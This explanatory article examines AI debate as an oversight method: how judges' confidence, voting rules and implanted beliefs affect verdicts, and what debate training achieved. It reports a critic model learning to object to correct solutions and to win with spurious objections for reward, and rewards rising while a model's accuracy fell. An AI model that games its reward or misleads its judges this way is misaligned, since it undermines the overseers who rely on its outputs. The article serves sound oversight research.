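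The judge voted without reporting its confidence, so a debate that made it more confident without changing any votes would not have affected training. The same is true when a human judge only picks a winner. But when the judge votes repeatedly, its confidence can affect the reward indirectly, because an undecided judge will sometimes vote each way. A judge that becomes too sure of a wrong answer might vote for it 8–0 instead of 5–3, which raises the reward for that answer from 0.63 to 1.

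A judge's confidence can also be used as the score for selecting solutions. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 on 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, scoring each solution by the probability a judge model gave to its being right. Instead of training a model, the researchers generated many solutions to each problem and picked those with the highest scores, which takes less computation and shows what training might favour. On the programming problems, this raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of solutions that worked. Adding a critic removed this effect. Also selecting the critic's most damaging criticisms made no measurable difference.

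In the simplest version of this procedure, which has no critic, only the ranking of the solutions matters, so the judge needs discrimination (the ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones) but not calibration. If the judge is 10 points too confident in every solution, the same one still comes first. Overconfidence does harm when it is greater for wrong solutions than for right ones.

### Approving an answer

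Confidence matters more when somebody has to approve an answer, because it often determines whether they check further. Irving and Askell (2019) argue in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that supervisors who are unsure usually have the safe option of waiting and gathering more information. A reviewer who feels sure has no reason to wait. If the reviewer must choose between two answers immediately, excess confidence does no additional harm, since the choice is the same either way.

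If a company approved answers only at a confidence of 85 or more, people like the judges of Carro and colleagues would approve about 28 out of 100, of which 7 would be wrong. Now suppose a discussion makes everyone 5 points more confident without making anyone more accurate. If another 12 judgments had been between 80 and 84, and 7 of those were right, the company would now approve 12 wrong answers instead of 7. (The 12 and the 7 are invented.)

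In training, too, approving a wrong answer is usually worse than rejecting a right one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that the first error teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward. In the three pairings of models where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges approved was 7 to 10 percentage points lower with debate than with consultancy. The share of right answers that they rejected was about the same.

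### Giving confident judges more votes

If more confident judges are more often right, a panel could give their votes more weight. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never met. A simple majority vote was right in 62.5% of groups, and a vote weighted by each person's confidence was right in 65.3%.

That difference amounts to two groups, and the gap was the same size before the debate, when the figures were 43.1% and 45.8%. The debate improved both methods equally, so there is no sign that it made confidence a better guide to whose vote to trust.

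The arithmetic of voting would predict most of the improvement. Individual accuracy in these experiments rose from about 48% before the debate to 59% afterwards. Three independent voters with those accuracies would produce a correct majority 47% and 63% of the time, respectively. Voting magnifies a small advantage but, as *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) points out, it does the same to a small disadvantage.

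Weighting judges' votes by confidence can go wrong even when a debate raises everyone's confidence by the same amount. Suppose one judge votes for answer A with a confidence of 85 and two vote for B with 40 each. A wins 85 to 80. If a lively debate adds 10 points to each rating, B wins 100 to 95, although nobody has changed their mind.

Stronger weighting carries a larger risk. If judges are independent and their accuracy is known, the best rule multiplies their odds of being right. One judge who is right 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1) should outvote five who are each right 60% of the time (combined odds of 7.6 to 1). But if the confident judge claims 90% and is really right only 60% of the time, like the others, the panel would be rejecting an answer with an 84% chance of being correct. This could happen on a question with a popular misconception, or in a panel with one member who is certain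 about everything.

In the same study, Carro and colleagues used panels of AI judges, all copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They gave each copy a general belief about the topic in its instructions, true for some copies and false for others. In panels of seven, four copies shared one belief and three had the other.

| Panel, after a debate | Plain majority is right | Confidence-weighted majority is right |
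|---|---|---|
| Three people | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Seven AI judges, four with the true belief | 91.9% | 81.3% |
| Seven AI judges, four with the false belief | 20.7% | 42.9% |

Weighting helped confident minorities overrule the majority, which was useful when the majority was wrong and harmful when it was right. On average, weighting was more accurate than plain voting, but only because the researchers gave half of the panels a mistaken majority. Plain voting would be more accurate if the majority were right in more than about 68% of panels (calculated from the table).

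### What an AI judge's confidence follows

Training requires far more verdicts than people can supply, so the judge will often be another AI model. In all seven multi-judge tests, the AI judges' average confidence fell by 3.3 to 4.7 points after the debate, whereas people's rose by about 9.

Confidence fell both among judges who became more accurate and among those who became less accurate, so the drop is not good evidence of healthy caution. Confidence depended mostly on whether an answer fitted the belief that the researchers had implanted. When the researchers controlled for whether the answer was correct, judges were 10.0 points more confident in answers that fitted this belief, while being correct added only 3.5 points.

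For judges with a true belief, confidence was a good sign of accuracy, with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.89. For those with a false belief, the AUC was 0.10 to 0.37, which is worse than guessing, because these judges were more confident when they were wrong. A developer who didn't already know the right answer couldn't tell which kind of judge had given a confidence rating.

Among the human judges, high confidence was a sign of accuracy, but comparing them with the AI judges isn't quite fair, because the human figures combine everyone while the AI figures separate judges by their beliefs. Among people too, those who began with the wrong general belief were no less confident than the others. The AI judges' instructions, which were to answer from an assigned perspective but change their minds if the arguments were good enough, may also have contributed to the contrast. Some of their confidence may come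 from following the first half of that instruction.

AI judges without implanted beliefs showed no consistent pattern either. After debates, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while its confidence stayed at 87. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that chance could explain, and its confidence fell by about 1 point. The most extreme case came from a test in which the researchers implanted a true belief in Gemma-3-4b, a small Google model, by altering its internal activity. Its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 28.4%, while its confidence stayed at 94.

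When they weren't given implanted beliefs, most AI judges were right more often than the human judges, probably because the facts were in their training data. But Khan and colleagues found that people outperformed AI judges in every format when the answer depended on a story that the judges couldn't see.

### Results of training with debate

Training rewards whatever the judge approves, so if the judge makes systematic errors, training can reward bad work along with good. Early attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success. Kenton and colleagues then asked whether training with debate also makes the model better at its task.

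In the training used as a comparison with debate, the same judge saw only Alice's solution. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising after its accuracy had started to fall. A developer who watched only the rewards would have thought the model was steadily improving, much like a judge who grows more confident without becoming more accurate. The judge also became less careful, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

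With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic, and a model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between them. The researchers consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

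These figures come from four training runs with debate, three without a critic, and one with the true answers, all on mathematics and with AI judges. Debate training was also slower. It worked only after the researchers limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words, because critics without a limit soon won almost every debate. However, a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain.

The researchers had instructed Bob, the critic, to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely did, because he earned more reward by objecting. The judge could then learn almost nothing from the mere fact that Bob objected.

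A critic may also recognize the correct answer but be unable to convince the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train Bob. Bob learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. The researchers suspect the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade.

A second round of argument helped when the judge was weak. The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. With only a critic, this judge became unreliable much sooner than the normal one. When Alice could also reply to Bob's critique, the model ended up almost as accurate as it did with the normal judge and no reply. Replies made no difference for the normal judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* similarly found that removing rebuttals did no measurable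 harm.

Training can improve a model without making the judge's verdicts more accurate. In a similar project that Kenton and colleagues describe, the critic learned to win with spurious objections, yet the model's solutions still became more accurate. A developer therefore has to measure the judge's accuracy separately from the trained model's.

### Why the judges need studying

Irving and Askell argued in 2019 that research on debate needs social scientists because debate's success depends partly on human psychology. They describe debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to change their mind could do better when good debaters point out the bias, but one who welcomes any argument for what they already believe could do worse, because the debaters would learn to supply such arguments. If so, debate may work only for judges above some threshold of ability. They stress that this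 is only an intuition and that the threshold could vary by question.

Later evidence from AI judges partly supports them. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. They found this with code, logic and mathematics, so the threshold for people or for questions about values is unknown.

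An informal experiment by Irving and Askell shows how a capable judge can fail. Two experts in theoretical computer science debated a technical question in front of a layperson, and one of them lied. The layperson chose the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest expert could easily have cleared this up but didn't know what the layperson was thinking. In the next debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout.

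In "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists," Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell proposed many more experiments with people as both debaters and judge, so that psychologists could start before AI systems could debate well enough. They wanted to know how well untrained people judge, whether researchers can identify or train better judges, and whether skill in one subject carries over to another. Research on forecasting had found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals, year after year, and they hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way.

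### Safeguards

Experiments on AI debate usually rely on questions with known answers, because researchers need them to measure accuracy. A developer could also mix such questions into a judge's ordinary work without saying which they are. This would measure how often the judge is right, and whether it is right more often when it is more confident. Precise measurement takes many questions. If a judge gets 60 out of 100 right, the true rate could be from about 50% to 69%, and even with 240 out of 400 it could be from 55% to 65%. The results may also overstate the judge's accuracy on its ordinary work, since questions with known answers tend to be ones people can check.

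Feedback could teach judges when to distrust their own impressions. The best evidence comes from related settings. People who learned the right answers became much less willing to follow a single AI adviser that had misled them, and quiz players became better at choosing between AI teammates. Irving and Askell report that a short course on probability improved people's forecasts for at least a year. Judges of debates may learn more slowly, because when both debaters are copies of one model, a judge can learn which kinds of argument to trust but not which debater.

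Tests of independent voting on AI debates favour collecting votes before any discussion. In the human experiments, discussion raised confidence without improving accuracy. Among Carro and colleagues' AI judges, three-member panels that had to reach a consensus fell from 49.0% to 44.0% accuracy during the discussion. Some of this fall may be due only to scoring, because the researchers counted the 4% of panels that couldn't agree as wrong. But judges in the minority gave in more often when the panel needed a consensus (54%) than when it didn't (25%). Even without that requirement, when the judges were copies of the same model, their confidence was useless as a sign of accuracy after discussion.

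Diverse panels of judges did better, though the evidence so far comes only from AI panels. When seven judges came from a mix of models and had different invented personalities, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The accuracy of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. Outvoted judges gave up right answers more often than wrong ones in the identical panels, but gave up wrong answers more often in the diverse panels. The researchers changed the models and the personalities together, so either could be responsible for the difference. Adding more judges made no reliable difference, as one would expect if copies of a model make the same mistakes.

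Explicit criteria help only if they favour the truth. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue about moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. The models won more often when they defended what they believed. But when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. A judge with a checklist of such qualities could therefore reward the less sincere side. Rules about layout can also fail to help. When Kenton and colleagues had the model write its solutions in short numbered steps, with no critic, its accuracy peaked lower and fell faster.

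Rules about the order of the arguments have more support. In the 2025 experiments, whoever spoke second in each round had an advantage, which researchers can avoid by having both sides write at the same time. Some judges are also influenced by which argument appears first on the page. In the later experiments by Carro and colleagues, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the correct answer came first and 42.4% when it came second. Swapping the order is an easy test that works even when nobody knows the right answer, because a judge whose verdict depends on the order is unreliable either way. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a judge is reliable, since a judge can be consistently wrong.

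*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes that, before using debate, developers check whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies the criticism. Debate helped in the study under these two conditions, but the researchers identified them from only five pairings of models, so the check still needs to be tested on new pairings.

### Better than one adviser, but how good?

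Debate has a fairly good record compared with a single unopposed adviser. People became more accurate after debates but not after consultancy, and the mathematics model learned more with a critic than without one. But with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and no implanted beliefs, accuracy fell after both debate and consultancy, and Carro and colleagues found no clear difference between the two. Still, a developer who has to choose between them, and has the extra computing power that debate requires, has reason to choose debate, especially when the judges are people.

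Debate may be safe enough for some uses and not for others. The best model trained with debate by Kenton and colleagues still got about one problem in four wrong. That might be acceptable for a tutor whose students check the answers, but not for software that controls a hospital's equipment. Judges' confidence isn't enough to establish that a system is safe, because it may not match how often they are right. Suppose judges approve 10,000 answers a year and are 90% confident in each. If their confidence is accurate, about 1,000 answers are wrong. If they are right only 75% of the time, 2,500 are wrong, and the developer will learn about the other 1,500 only by checking a sample of approved answers or by waiting for something to fail.
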